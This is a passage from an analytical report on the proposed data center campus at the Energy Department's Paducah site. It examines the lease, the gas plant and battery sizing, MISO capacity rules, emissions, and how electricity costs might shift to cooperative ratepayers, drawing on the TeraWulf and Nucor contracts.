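The tenant would almost certainly be responsible for new pollution. In its 2025 request for information, the department suggested that developers might have to accept all costs and liabilities from construction and operation. Under the draft lease it attached to the Oak Ridge competition, the tenant would accept all liability for injuries and property damage related to its use of the land and would have to carry insurance, according to Sweetspot.

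Responsibility would be harder to assign if a contractor digging foundations spread soil that the uranium plant had polluted decades earlier, because the department and Brookfield could each blame the other. A good record of the land's condition before the lease would help settle such a dispute. The department's survey of a 188-acre parcel on the southeastern side of the site drew on old operating records, historical photographs and interviews with current and former workers, West Kentucky Star reported.

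### Rent, term and signature

The partners were still negotiating the lease when they announced the project in July. CRE Daily's *Brookfield, NextEra to Build $100B Data Center in Kentucky*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the parties had not finalized the contracts. It also mentioned talks on sharing revenue but did not specify who would share it.

The department would probably have announced a signing, as it did for General Matter in *Energy Department Turns Liabilities Into Assets*. It signed General Matter's lease within four months of excluding it from environmental study. For Parcel B, seven months had passed by early December without an announcement. Brookfield's lease is much larger and more complicated, so the delay doesn't necessarily mean the talks are in trouble.

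The department and Brookfield have not published the rent or length of the lease, but the department's plans for other sites give some idea of what to expect. At Oak Ridge, it proposed 20 to 30 years with options to renew, and left the rent to be decided. In Idaho, it planned separate periods for development, construction and at least 10 years of operation, followed by time to dismantle the project and restore the land, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2025).

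A 20-year lease at Paducah would need a different structure under the Hall Amendment, such as 10 years followed by a long renewal. Lenders would want that renewal to be as close to automatic as possible, because the partners' estimates cover the project's first 20 years. Lenders would also look closely at when the department could end the lease early. The Oak Ridge draft allowed early termination for reasons including a national emergency and a change in the laboratory's mission.

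## The gas plant and batteries at full size

The finished project would run mainly on natural gas. NextEra's turbines would send power into the regional grid day and night, and the campus would draw up to 1.8 GW from the same grid. The batteries would charge when electricity was plentiful and discharge a few hours later, when it was scarce. The partners have published the maximum size of each part but few engineering details, so any estimate of the system's performance relies partly on arithmetic and comparisons with similar plants.

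### A plant on the grid

The U.S. Department of Energy calls the gas plant "grid-connected", and the role of the two cooperatives fits that description. Some news reports, such as Associated Press' *Federal government to turn a Kentucky uranium plant* (2026), describe the complex as having "its own" power plant, which could suggest instead that the generators feed the campus directly and that the campus can run without the grid.

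The difference matters most when a turbine fails. With a private supply, the campus would need spare generators on site or would have to switch off computers. On the grid, other power plants can fill the gap, as long as they have power to spare and the lines can carry it. The grid connection also lets NextEra sell any power the campus doesn't use. Nobody can trace electricity on the grid from one turbine to one customer, so "dedicated" refers more to funding than to a physical connection. NextEra Energy uses the word for resources "paid for and built specifically for the project".

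Big Rivers belongs to the grid and power market run by the Midcontinent Independent System Operator (MISO), which covers much of the central United States. MISO offers a "zero-injection" agreement for generators that sit beside a large customer and send no power to the grid. Wood Mackenzie, a research firm, considers it one of MISO's main responses to data centers. The partners promise to deliver surplus power to the region, so NextEra could not put the whole plant under such an agreement. NextEra would need an ordinary connection agreement, which MISO grants only after studying whether the network can take the power.

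MISO has a fast track for plants that meet a near-term need. MISO (2026) told federal regulators that a developer can get an agreement through it in "significantly less time" than through the standard queue. Gas developers seem to have benefited from MISO's efforts to add supply. RTO Insider reported that Beth Soholt, who runs the Clean Grid Alliance, complained that those efforts had led overwhelmingly to new gas plants.

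NextEra has not announced a request to connect the Paducah plant by either route. Where it connects will also matter, because TVA owns many of the old uranium plant's lines and runs its own grid outside MISO.

### Which turbines, and how many

NextEra has also not announced a turbine type or an equipment order. The two main options are a simple-cycle plant, which burns gas to spin a turbine and releases the hot exhaust, and a combined-cycle plant, which uses that exhaust to make steam for a second turbine. The second turbine yields roughly 50% more electricity from the same gas.

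Simple-cycle turbines cost less and start faster, so utilities often reserve them for when demand is highest. TVA added 750 MW of gas units at its Paradise site, also in western Kentucky, at the end of 2023. The units can reach full power within 11 minutes, according to Louisville Public Media (2024).

Combined cycle seems more likely at Paducah. A data center uses power around the clock, so the savings on fuel would soon outweigh the higher cost of construction. The partners also say in their list of frequently asked questions that the gas plant needs water "to support electricity production" as well as for cooling, which sounds like a steam system. (This is only a hint, because some simple-cycle plants use water as well.)

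The Paducah partners hope to open their gas plant in 2032, which also fits the schedule of another planned gas plant in Kentucky. The power company PPL expects to start a 645 MW combined-cycle unit elsewhere in the state in the second quarter of that year, according to Marcellus Drilling News' *PPL Adds Another 645-MW Gas Plant in Kentucky for Data Centers* (2026). The Paducah plant would be three times as large.

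The number of units matters almost as much as the type. With four 500 MW units, losing one would leave 1.5 GW, 0.3 GW less than the campus uses at full load. With fewer, larger units, losing one would leave a larger shortfall. The table shows how long the batteries could cover the shortfall if they started full and held four hours' worth of energy, or 10.4 GWh.

| Possible layout | Output after losing one unit | Shortfall at full load | Time the batteries could cover it |
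|---|---|---|---|
| Ten units of 200 MW | 1.8 GW | None | Not needed |
| Four units of 500 MW | 1.5 GW | 0.3 GW | 35 hours |
| Three units of 645 MW | 1.29 GW | 0.51 GW | 20 hours |
| Two units of 1,000 MW | 1.0 GW | 0.8 GW | 13 hours |

In any of these layouts, the batteries could therefore cover a short breakdown, but not a major repair or the routine maintenance that takes a large unit out of service for weeks. During those weeks, the campus would have to buy power from elsewhere on the grid or use less.

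Turbines are hard to get because manufacturers have long backlogs, but NextEra is better placed than most buyers. According to Megaproject, in December 2025 it was planning about 20 GW of gas plants in 11 states. A company buying on that scale can probably reserve turbines early and decide later where to put them. But Paducah will have to compete with NextEra's other customers for them.

### Testing the 4.6 GW

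The trade press has repeated the partners' figure of "4.6 GW of dedicated generation resources." Patel (2026), in *Brookfield, NextEra to Develop $100B Data Center Campus at DOE's Paducah Site*, used it in the headline. The project could deliver 4.6 GW only until the batteries ran out. After that, it could deliver 2 GW.

In a good year, the gas plant would produce about as much electricity as the campus would use at full size. Running at its full 1.8 GW, the campus would use 15.8 terawatt-hours (TWh, thousands of gigawatt-hours) a year. A 2 GW plant would produce 17.5 TWh if it ran at full power every hour, but no plant does. A good year would be 90% of that, or 15.8 TWh.

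The batteries cannot add to that total. If they are four-hour batteries, a common size in the United States, they could power the whole campus for about 5.8 hours.

Recharging the batteries is harder because, with every turbine running and the campus at full load, only 0.2 GW would be left for them. Charging them at that rate would take 52 hours, or about 61 allowing for the roughly 15% of energy that batteries typically lose between charging and discharging. To use the batteries every day, NextEra would have to charge them partly with power from other plants on the grid, unless the campus ran well below its maximum.

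The Paducah American Energy Hub partners say the campus would use batteries to avoid straining the grid "during times of peak local consumption". On a hot afternoon, the batteries could power the campus for several hours while the gas plant supplied other customers. If the gas plant and batteries both ran at full output, the project could in theory send 2.8 GW to other customers for four hours, about two and a half times Big Rivers' present capacity. The lines and the connection agreement might well allow much less. Recharging the batteries would later take more energy than they had delivered, preferably at night, when demand is lower.

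### How MISO counts gas and batteries

Utilities in MISO must show that they have enough capacity to meet their customers' expected peak demand, plus a reserve. If Big Rivers takes on the campus, its requirement would grow by up to 1.8 GW plus the reserve. MISO credits most plants with less than their full size, because any plant may fail when the region needs it.

For gas plants, the credit currently depends largely on how well they have performed when supply was tight. For a battery, MISO generally counts the output it can sustain for four hours, with a deduction for breakdowns. The credit therefore depends heavily on how long the batteries can run at full power, which the partners have not announced. Batteries with 10.4 GWh of storage would count for up to 2.6 GW, while batteries of the same power with 5.2 GWh would count for up to 1.3 GW.

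These rules will change before the gas plant opens. MISO plans to start using a method called direct loss of load in the 2028/29 planning year, according to Utility Dive. ESIG's *load weather and renewables in probabilistic modeling*, a set of slides from an association of grid engineers, describes the method's two steps. MISO first models the hours when the region is most likely to run short of power and works out how much each class of plant, such as gas or storage, would contribute then. It then divides each class's total among its plants according to their record in past high-risk hours.

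The new method should suit batteries because it gives heavy weight to the 65 riskiest hours of each season and rewards storage that can discharge on demand, according to Energy Central's *MISO's new method for capacity accreditation benefits storage more than solar*. The American Clean Power Association, a trade group, was less confident. Its *MISO Storage Reforms* (2025) called capacity credit "an active high impact challenge" and counted 37 GW in MISO's connection queue. If developers build much of that, the remaining shortages will tend to be long, and MISO may then give a four-hour battery less credit.

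Nobody can know the percentages for 2032 yet, because they will depend on which other plants exist by then. But it is possible to work out how high the credit for gas would have to be. Call the credit *c* and the required reserve *m*, both as fractions. The gas plant alone covers the campus's requirement only if

2.0 × *c* ≥ 1.8 × (1 + *m*)

With no reserve, MISO would have to credit the plant with at least 90% of its size. A 5% reserve would raise that minimum to 94.5%. With a reserve above about 11%, the plant would be too small even if it never failed.

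Winter would be the hardest season because gas plants fail more often in extreme cold, when equipment freezes and fuel can run short, and many fail at once. In its reliability study for 2025–26, MISO estimated that such failures at coal and gas plants added 7,265 MW to the region's requirements in winter and nothing in summer. The Paducah gas plant alone would therefore probably not earn enough winter credit to cover the campus.

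With the batteries included, the project would probably have more capacity than the campus needs. If MISO credited the gas plant at 80% of its full output and the batteries at only 50%, together they would count for 2.9 GW, well above what the campus would need with any plausible reserve. The Energy Department's claim that generation and storage together would exceed the campus's needs is therefore fairly convincing for capacity. The partners' fact sheet makes a stronger claim, that the gas plant alone would provide the excess. The plant's maximum output would exceed the campus's needs by 0.2 GW, but the capacity MISO would credit in winter probably would not.

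### When the region would get a surplus

Only the gas plant can provide a lasting surplus of energy, so the surplus could not begin before 2032. The batteries could arrive in 2028, but the campus would still need another source of power for the next four years.

After that, the surplus would depend mostly on how much power the campus used. If it averaged 80% of its maximum, it would use 1.44 GW and leave up to 0.56 GW for others while all the turbines ran. The region might gain most if the data center grew more slowly than planned, because NextEra could then finish the gas plant before Brookfield had filled the campus. With the campus at half load, 1.1 GW would be spare.

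The surplus would probably be smallest on hot afternoons, when the region needs it. Gas turbines produce less power in hot weather because the air is thinner, and the campus's cooling system would use more. If 2 GW is the plant's output in mild weather, a 10% loss on a very hot day would eliminate the surplus. The partners have not said what temperature the 2 GW figure is based on.

The partners and the department both announced a 2 GW gas plant, and the partners' figure is a maximum. Some reports give a higher number. Heatmap News' *The Most Important Data Center Election You’ve Never Heard Of* (2026) puts the plant at roughly 2.5 GW, which would leave a much wider margin of 0.7 GW.

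A surplus of 0.2 GW would be small for the region but not for the local utilities. By the usual rule of thumb, it could supply about 150,000 homes, while Big Rivers' three member cooperatives together serve just over 120,000 homes, farms, businesses and industries. But the partners have said they would send the surplus to the broader grid, where local customers would have no special claim to it.

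Companies offered 141 GW of capacity in MISO's auction for summer 2026, according to Utility Dive, so another 0.2 GW would have increased the total by about 0.14%. At that auction's annual prices, 0.2 GW of fully credited capacity would be worth roughly $9 million a year.

The region may not be short of power by then, either. Utility Dive reported on a survey in which MISO's projected capacity beyond its required reserve grows from 11.5 GW in summer 2028 to 39 GW in summer 2031. Newer demand forecasts make those margins much smaller, and many planned plants may never open. Still, the partners' claim that the project's surplus would put "downward pressure" on energy costs looks weak. A surplus this small could lower prices slightly in some hours, and the batteries might do more than the gas plant by delivering power when it is most expensive.

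### Smoothing the load from AI training

The batteries could also even out the data center's power use, which can rise and fall sharply within seconds during AI training. Batteries are good at this, but the partners have not mentioned it in their public material.

The jumps happen because thousands of chips calculate at the same time, then slow down together while they exchange results. Power use falls and rises with each round, and it drops further when the system pauses to save its progress or when a fault stops the run. Meta's engineers reported swings of tens of megawatts when they trained Llama 3 on about 16,000 chips. Paducah could hold many times that number. If one training run used half of the campus's 1.2 GW of compute capacity, and its power fell by 40% at each pause, the load would swing by 240 MW.

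A gas turbine can't follow changes that fast, and repeated swings can wear out its shaft and disturb the voltage for other customers. A battery's electronics respond in a fraction of a second, so it could discharge when the chips sped up and charge when they slowed down. A 240 MW swing lasting five seconds involves only a third of a megawatt-hour, a tiny part of what four-hour batteries would hold.

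It does somewhat limit how NextEra could run the batteries. They could never be completely full or empty, because they would need room to both charge and discharge. They would also have to keep some power in reserve, which should be manageable because their 2.6 GW is 0.8 GW more than the campus could draw.

The batteries' location may be the bigger problem. If they stood several miles away, they could protect the wider grid from swings in the campus's power demand, but the lines and transformers serving the campus would still carry every swing. Brookfield or its tenants might therefore put smaller batteries or other storage inside the buildings, or use software that keeps the chips busy during pauses. They would need less of this if the tenants mostly ran finished models for millions of users, because so many separate requests average out to a much steadier load.

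A sudden loss of the whole load would be more dangerous than the regular swings. Data centers can switch to backup power when they detect a fault on the grid, and in northern Virginia in July 2024 a single fault led them to drop about 1,500 MW at once. The grid then has too much power, and operators must quickly cut generation. At Paducah, the batteries could absorb up to 2.6 GW of the excess if they had room to charge. MISO has not finished its requirements for large loads or its rules for zero-injection generators, according to slides it prepared for Indiana's regulator.

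### Fuel and carbon dioxide

NextEra has not published the plant's efficiency, but new combined-cycle plants are similar enough for a reasonable estimate. They turn about 53% of the energy in their gas into electricity, which means burning about 6,400 British thermal units (Btu) for each kilowatt-hour. Supplying the campus at full load for a year would then take

15.8 billion kWh × 6,400 Btu = 101 trillion Btu

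At full size, the gas plant would burn about 97 billion cubic feet of gas a year, or 270 million a day, roughly 0.3% of what the United States uses. Burning gas releases about 53 kilograms of carbon dioxide per million Btu, so the plant would emit about 5.4 million metric tons a year, as much as 1.2 million typical American cars do.

Generating the same electricity with simple-cycle turbines at 34% efficiency would burn about 152 billion cubic feet of gas and release 8.4 million tons of carbon dioxide a year. The choice of turbine could change emissions by 3 million tons a year, more than any other undecided part of the design.

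The campus will probably not run at full load all year. At an average load of 80%, emissions from supplying it with a combined-cycle plant would fall to about 4.3 million tons, although NextEra might keep the turbines running and sell the surplus power. Charging and discharging the batteries once a day would raise emissions by wasting about 0.7 TWh a year, or 4% of the campus's full-load use. These figures exclude methane leaks from wells and pipelines, and the partners have not announced a plan to capture the carbon dioxide.

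At full output, a 2 GW combined-cycle plant would need about 300 million cubic feet of gas a day, and a simple-cycle plant would need about 460 million. NextEra has not said which pipeline would supply it. Several interstate lines cross western Kentucky, and Marcellus Drilling News' *NextEra to Build 2 GW of New Gas Plants* (2026) describes the state as the western end of a system that reaches toward Appalachia. Those lines may not have enough spare capacity, and NextEra may have to pay for new compressors or a connecting pipe. In late 2025, NextEra agreed to buy Symmetry Energy Solutions, which supplies gas to customers in 34 states. That should help NextEra buy and schedule fuel, but it does not add pipeline capacity.

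The type of pipeline contract would affect how much the campus could rely on the gas plant. Under a firm contract, NextEra would pay for guaranteed pipeline space all year. An interruptible contract is cheaper, but the pipeline company can cut off deliveries when other customers need the space, typically in the coldest weeks of winter. Fuel oil stored in tanks could then run the plant for a few days, if NextEra chose turbines that can burn it.

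## Who would pay for the electricity supply

The partners promise that the campus will pay for its own electricity supply. John Ketchum, who runs NextEra, made the strongest version of this promise in the company's July release, saying there would be "not a dollar of added cost" on an existing customer's bill. Elsewhere in the release, the promise covers only current residential and small-business customers, leaving out factories, which also buy power from the local cooperatives.

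Whether the promise holds will depend mostly on the unpublished contract between the campus, Jackson Purchase and Big Rivers. The best available guide is the contract Big Rivers signed in March 2026 for TeraWulf's data center in Hancock County. Big Rivers' earlier deal with a steel mill is a warning, because other customers ended up paying for some of the mill's fuel.

### From the campus to the power plant

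Brookfield, or a company it sets up for the purpose, would pay its electricity bills to Jackson Purchase. Jackson Purchase would keep a fee and pass the rest on to Big Rivers. Big Rivers would also keep a fee, then pay for the power, either through MISO's market or directly to NextEra.

The money would take this route because of Kentucky law. Customers in the state can't choose their electricity seller, and the Kentucky Public Service Commission has exclusive authority over utilities' rates and service. If NextEra sold power directly to the campus, it might become a Kentucky utility and need the commission's approval for its prices. Using a seller that the commission already regulates avoids this problem, even if Jackson Purchase had no automatic right to serve the site.

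Jackson Purchase normally buys its power from Big Rivers, which it partly owns. The commission has enforced this kind of arrangement elsewhere in the state. In 2018 it stopped South Kentucky Rural Electric Cooperative from buying power through the bank Morgan Stanley, because the cooperative had agreed to get most of its electricity from its wholesale supplier, according to Daily Energy Insider's *Kentucky PSC rejects South Kentucky Rural Electric Cooperative Corp. power purchase proposal*.

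The two Paducah cooperatives have used this arrangement before. In February the Kentucky Public Service Commission (2026) accepted their contract with Block Mining, a bitcoin-mining company. Big Rivers buys power for Block Mining in the MISO market and charges the company what the power costs.

NextEra's role is less clear. It could sell its output to Big Rivers under a long-term contract, or sell everything into the MISO market and make a separate financial deal with Brookfield, in which one side compensates the other when market prices rise or fall. The choice matters a lot to existing customers because, under a long-term contract, Big Rivers would probably owe NextEra fixed payments for many years, even if the campus closed. Under a separate deal, NextEra and Brookfield would share that risk.

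If the campus stopped paying for its electricity, customers well beyond Paducah would probably share the loss. Under the TeraWulf contract, the retail cooperative owes Big Rivers only the money it collects from the data center. Most of any unpaid bill therefore falls on Big Rivers, which its three member cooperatives own. A similar clause at Paducah would protect Jackson Purchase's 23,000 members from carrying the loss alone, but would expose the other two cooperatives' members to part of it.

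### The Ratepayer Protection Pledge

The partners say the project fulfills the Ratepayer Protection Pledge, which President Trump first proposed in February 2026. The White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026) commits companies to build, bring or buy new power for their data centers and pay its full cost. They also agree to pay for the new lines and equipment that serve the data centers, and to pay for power and infrastructure "whether they use the electricity or not".

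Seven companies signed the Ratepayer Protection Pledge in March: Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. In July, the White House's *President Trump’s Ratepayer Protection Pledge Secures American AI Dominance, Protects Consumers* (2026) announced more than 200 more signatories, including utilities, developers, cooperatives and states. Big Rivers is one of them, according to WKMS's *With more data centers on the horizon, communities worry about rising electricity* (2026). The White House announcement did not include a full list, so it is unclear whether Brookfield and NextEra signed the pledge or only promised to follow it. Twenty-three governors signed an addendum. Kentucky's governor, Andy Beshear, did not, but he issued an executive order in August with his own requirements for data center developers.

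Nobody can enforce the pledge directly, because it is voluntary, names no agency to check compliance and sets no penalty for breaking it. Power Magazine's *Hyperscalers Sign White House Pledge to Fund Data Center Power, Grid Upgrades* describes it as non-regulatory. The companies' promise to cover "adequate" network upgrade costs also leaves room to argue about how much is adequate.

The pledge could still affect the Paducah contract because companies that sign the pledge agree to negotiate separate rates with their utilities. The utilities can enforce a contract containing those rates once the Public Service Commission approves it.

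### Four ways costs could shift

**Transmission.** A large customer may need new substations and lines, and if it doesn't pay for them, the utility has to recover the cost from its other customers. Big Rivers Electric Corporation's *Justified DataPower LLC/TeraWulf Inc. Retail Electric Service Agreement* (2026) requires the data center to deposit the estimated cost of any new facilities. Big Rivers later bills or refunds the difference between the deposit and the actual cost. TeraWulf may need few new facilities because it inherited the smelter's 482 MW connection, but at Paducah the same clause would have to cover gigawatt-scale substations and probably long stretches of line.

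A contract between a cooperative and its customer cannot keep households from paying for regional transmission lines. MISO spreads the cost of its largest transmission projects across the utilities that use its grid. TeraWulf pays a share based on its own demand, but if MISO builds a line mainly to serve new data centers, households pay a share too. Discussing data center contracts in the Chicago area, Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) member Judy Chang warned that privately negotiated agreements "may not be sufficient" to protect other customers from unfair cost shifts, Utility Dive reported.

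If the campus paid a fixed price for electricity and fuel or market power became more expensive, someone else would have to cover the difference. TeraWulf's data center pays the MISO price for each hour's electricity, with no markup, and Big Rivers keeps those purchases in a separate MISO account. The data center has no claim on power from Big Rivers' own plants, so existing members keep the benefit of those plants. Similar terms would be especially important at Paducah before the gas plant opens, when the campus would need another source of power.

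**Capacity.** Big Rivers must also pay for enough generating capacity to meet TeraWulf's expected peak demand, plus a reserve. It buys this capacity in MISO's annual auction and charges TeraWulf the auction price. Because Big Rivers commits for a whole year, TeraWulf must pay for the year in advance or provide collateral for the full amount.

A large new buyer can also push up the auction price for everyone, even if it is billed correctly. Adding power plants prevents this, so NextEra's gas plant and batteries would protect other customers in a way that the TeraWulf contract can't, provided they open before most of the campus does. Big Rivers owns 936 MW of capacity, so its existing members would feel less of any increase than customers of utilities that buy most of theirs.

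A gas plant takes decades to pay off, and it could be left unused if the data center closes or never reaches full capacity. TeraWulf's contract with Big Rivers lasts 15 years, with a minimum charge based on the full 482 MW for the first six. After that, TeraWulf can reduce the contracted amount with at least 18 months' notice. Those terms may be enough for TeraWulf, because Big Rivers isn't building a power plant to serve it, but they would be a weak safeguard if Big Rivers committed to 20 years of payments for a plant at Paducah.

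### A campus that uses half its power

The table shows what the Paducah campus would pay in a month if it signed a contract like TeraWulf's for 1.8 GW but used a constant 0.9 GW. The capacity price is close to MISO's 2026 auction average, and the other prices are round numbers chosen for illustration. Big Rivers has not disclosed the fees that it and Kenergy will charge TeraWulf. For simplicity, the capacity charge leaves out the reserve.

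| Charge | Assumed price | What the bill is based on | Full use | Half use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | $40 per MWh | Electricity used | $52.56 million | $26.28 million |
| Capacity | $3.75 per kW | Peak forecast for the year | $6.75 million | $6.75 million |
| Transmission | $3 per kW | Contracted 1.8 GW | $5.40 million | $5.40 million |
| Cooperatives' fees | $1 per kW | Contracted 1.8 GW | $1.80 million | $1.80 million |
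| Total | | | $66.51 million | $40.23 million |

If the campus used half as much electricity, it would pay about 60% of the full bill, so its average cost would rise from about $51 to $61 per megawatt-hour.

Without the minimum charge, the transmission payments and fees would also fall by half, and the cooperatives would collect $3.6 million less a month. If Big Rivers had counted on that money when it set its other rates, it might have to raise them. The shortfall would be $43 million a year, or about $360 for each of the roughly 121,000 customers of Big Rivers' member cooperatives if they shared it equally.

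The TeraWulf contract's "take or pay" minimum covers only transmission and the cooperatives' fees. The data center pays for energy only as it uses it, and its capacity charge depends on a peak that it forecasts each year. If the campus were half empty, it could forecast 0.9 GW for the next year and halve that charge. This works as long as Big Rivers buys power in the market, since it can then buy less.

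Under a long-term contract with NextEra, Big Rivers could owe a fixed amount each month however much power the campus used. If it agreed to pay $15 per kilowatt each month for the 2 GW gas plant, roughly what a new plant might need to repay its construction cost, it would owe $30 million a month. The TeraWulf contract allows such special supply deals at the data center's request and makes the data center responsible for all their costs. If the Paducah campus had the same terms, it would owe the full $30 million even when half empty, less whatever Big Rivers earned by selling the spare power.

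### If the campus stopped paying

Other customers would face a much greater risk if the company running the campus went bankrupt. TeraWulf has to provide collateral worth twice its highest expected monthly bill, on top of the year's capacity cost. If it misses a payment, the cooperatives can draw on the collateral, cut off its power or end the contract. The agreement binds a subsidiary, Justified DataPower LLC, and requires no guarantee from TeraWulf itself. The published version has no exit fee.

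In the example above, the main collateral would be about $120 million, which might not cover three days of power during a winter storm. At full load the campus would use 43,200 MWh a day, so if market prices averaged $1,000 per MWh, three days of power would cost about $130 million. For such emergencies, the TeraWulf contract lets Big Rivers send a bill every day once unpaid bills exceed the collateral, and the data center must pay by the next business day.

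None of this would cover a long-term contract for the gas plant. If the campus closed after five years of a 20-year contract, Big Rivers would still owe NextEra $5.4 billion under the assumptions above. Collateral for one year's capacity would cover only $360 million of that. Big Rivers could sell the plant's power to others. At 2026 auction prices, 2 GW of fully credited capacity would bring in about $90 million a year, plus any profit on the energy. But the small cooperative could still face a very large shortfall.

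The easiest way to avoid this would be for NextEra to keep the risk. The partners may intend this, since NextEra plans to own the plant. Otherwise the contract would need an exit fee that covers the remaining payments, or a guarantee from a Brookfield company with enough money to make them.

### Why the commission approved TeraWulf

The commission suspended the TeraWulf contract in May 2026 to investigate it. The state attorney general joined the case and sent Big Rivers questions, but the docket lists no testimony against the contract. On July 28, a day after a public meeting in Hancock County, the parties asked the commission to decide without an evidentiary hearing.

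WEKU (2026) reported that people at the meeting worried about higher electricity bills, pollution, noise and water use. Gary Elder, who had worked at the smelter for 40 years, told the commission that his bills were high and that he feared data centers would raise them further. A lawyer with an environmental group also brought up the problem of regional transmission costs.

The commission approved the contract on August 21. According to *State utility regulator approves contract for hyperscale data center in Hancock County* (Niemeyer, 2026), the commission found in its 30-page order that the contract had "adequate protections" for other customers, allocated the financial risks appropriately and set fair rates. It noted that TeraWulf would pay for the power it used from the market and for its own transmission upgrades, and that the contract included protections in case the company used much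 less electricity than expected. The commission also gave some weight to the expected jobs and to the tens of millions of dollars the utility could receive, but noted that the local tax revenue was "not guaranteed".

Existing customers could gain because Big Rivers shares income above a set financial target. It uses 60% of the excess to pay down past costs that it would otherwise recover through rates, and gives customers the other 40% as bill credits. TeraWulf's fees would add to that income, and TeraWulf doesn't qualify for the credits. The Paducah campus would be almost four times as large as TeraWulf's project, so even a small fee per kilowatt could noticeably lower local bills.

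The approval is good evidence that the commission will accept this type of contract and that Big Rivers can write one. It is weaker evidence about Paducah, because the commission did not have to consider a new 2 GW power plant or a customer larger than the rest of Big Rivers' system.

### How other customers paid for a steel mill's fuel

Big Rivers signed a contract in 2019 to supply electricity to a steel mill that Nucor was building in Meade County. The commission approved the contract in 2020. Once the mill opened, Nucor would pay a fixed price for energy, without the monthly fuel charge that other customers pay. Big Rivers told the commission it expected the price to cover the extra cost of serving the mill and some of its own fixed costs.

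The monthly fuel charge lets Big Rivers recover fuel and purchased-power costs that its ordinary rates don't cover. It works out the charge for each kilowatt-hour as follows:

fuel charge = (fuel and purchased-power costs ÷ kilowatt-hours sold) − 2.09 cents

Ordinary rates already include the 2.09 cents. Big Rivers counted the cost of serving Nucor but left Nucor's electricity out of the kilowatt-hours it divided the costs by, which raised the charge for everyone else.

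Suppose Big Rivers spent $3 on fuel to supply 100 kilowatt-hours, and the mill used 20 of them. Counting all 100 gives an average fuel cost of 3 cents per kilowatt-hour and a fuel charge of 0.91 cents. Counting only the other 80 gives an average of 3.75 cents and a charge of 1.66 cents, so the other customers would pay for all the fuel, including the mill's.

In a report the commission ordered, Big Rivers Electric Corporation said its chief executive had asked staff in October 2022 whether it could recover Nucor's costs through the fuel charge. Most of the staff who met to discuss it, including the general counsel and chief financial officer, thought that would be improper. The chief executive used the fuel charge to recover the costs anyway. The board did not discuss the decision until after his successor, Don Gulley, arrived at the beginning of 2024.

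Gulley estimated the cost to other customers at about $11 million a year, according to Forward Kentucky's *Kentuckians paid millions in electricity costs for a steel mill*. That averages around $90 a year per customer, though large users pay more than households. If the cost stayed at that level until the arrangement ends in 2031, it would total about $100 million.

Gulley and the leaders of the three member cooperatives, including Jackson Purchase, argued that the mill's economic benefits were worth the higher fuel charges. The mill employs more than 400 people, and Big Rivers considered the contract terms necessary to attract it. Gulley also warned that ordering refunds would be a "nuclear option" that could force an emergency rate increase and damage the cooperative's credit.

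On May 29, 2026, in the docket for *An Electronic Examination of the Application of the Fuel Adjustment Clause* (2024), the Kentucky Public Service Commission approved the past charges and did not order refunds. It told Big Rivers to start counting Nucor's electricity in the fuel calculation, but only after a replacement charge was in place. Big Rivers filed the replacement, called an Interim Energy Adjustment, in June. It would recover the reasonable cost of serving Nucor through a separate line on other customers' bills, so those customers would probably keep paying for Nucor but could see how much.

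Byron Gary of the Kentucky Resources Council thinks something similar could happen with data centers. He told the Kentucky Lantern that if utilities negotiate one-off contracts with very large customers, costs could be "missed and socialized" across everyone else's bills. The Nucor case supports his concern, because the commission had reviewed and approved that contract years before it dealt with the fuel charge.

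The utilities say they now write contracts that put the costs on the large customer. Arnold says Kentucky's cooperatives do this through contract terms, collateral and regulatory review. Gulley named protecting existing members as the first of his principles for data centers. The TeraWulf contract avoids the Nucor problem because the data center pays the market cost of its power and Big Rivers leaves both the cost and the sales out of the fuel charge. The Paducah American Energy Hub partners promise a "cost-of-service structure", which sounds closer to TeraWulf's terms than to Nucor's fixed price.

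LINK nky reported that Gary reviewed several Kentucky utilities' general rules for data centers and called them a "starting point". His checklist covers payment for infrastructure, minimum bills, collateral or an exit fee, and whether a utility requires data centers to bring their own power plant. TeraWulf's contract includes infrastructure payments, minimum bills, and collateral. The Paducah project would add the power plant, which meets another item on Gary's list but creates the risk that a very expensive plant will have no customer.

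### Where the Paducah contract stands

Big Rivers and Jackson Purchase do not appear to have filed the Paducah contract by early December 2026. They had announced no filing, and the contract was not among the open cases Big Rivers listed in August. Its price, length, minimum bill and collateral are therefore unknown, as is the arrangement with NextEra.

In the TeraWulf case, the commission set a deadline of October 13, six months after the filing, and finished early. On the same timetable, a contract filed in January 2027 would get a decision by July. TeraWulf's contract also needed approval from MISO and from the Rural Utilities Service, a federal agency that lends to rural cooperatives. The Paducah contract will probably need both approvals too.

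The public may not see the price even after a filing. Big Rivers asked the commission to keep the TeraWulf fees confidential indefinitely, arguing that competitors could use them, and the commission has granted such requests before. Customers could check which costs the campus had agreed to cover, but perhaps not how much the cooperatives would earn for taking the risk.

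## The $100 billion: what it buys and where it comes from

Electricity would be one of the smaller costs of running the campus. At about $51 per megawatt-hour, power for a fully used campus would cost roughly $800 million a year. The partners put the cost of the whole project at $100 billion. Brookfield has a separate $100 billion program to invest in AI infrastructure worldwide, and its executives have described the two in ways that make them easy to confuse.

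### Two different sums

The joint release from NextEra Energy gives $100 billion as the cost of Paducah alone, and at the event Brookfield's chief executive, Bruce Flatt, called that sum only the first phase of Brookfield's plans in western Kentucky. In the same release, however, Flatt called Paducah "the seed of our plan to invest $100 billion in AI infrastructure," which makes Paducah sound like a small first part of a $100 billion plan.

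Brookfield launched the program in November 2025, eight months before the Department of Energy chose the firm for the Paducah site, so the program's size can't have come from an estimate for Paducah. Two days before the Paducah announcement, Brookfield also said it would invest up to $9 billion in AI infrastructure in South Korea, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Brookfield to commit up to $9 billion* (2026). If Paducah used $100 billion of the program's money, none would be left for South Korea.

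A week later, Sikander Rashid, who runs Brookfield's AI infrastructure business, gave the clearest description on the earnings call for the part of Brookfield that manages other people's money. He said Paducah was "expected to attract up to $100 billion of private investment" (Brookfield Asset Management's *Q2 2026 Conference Call & Webcast Transcript* (2026)). That wording makes $100 billion a maximum and means other companies could pay for much of it. Neither executive said how much Brookfield itself would invest, or how much of that would come from the program.

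(Rashid also said the campus would support more than 2 GW of computing, where the July release has over 1.2 GW. A campus that draws 1.8 GW can't run 2 GW of computers, so he probably misspoke or had a later expansion in mind.)

### Brookfield's AI program

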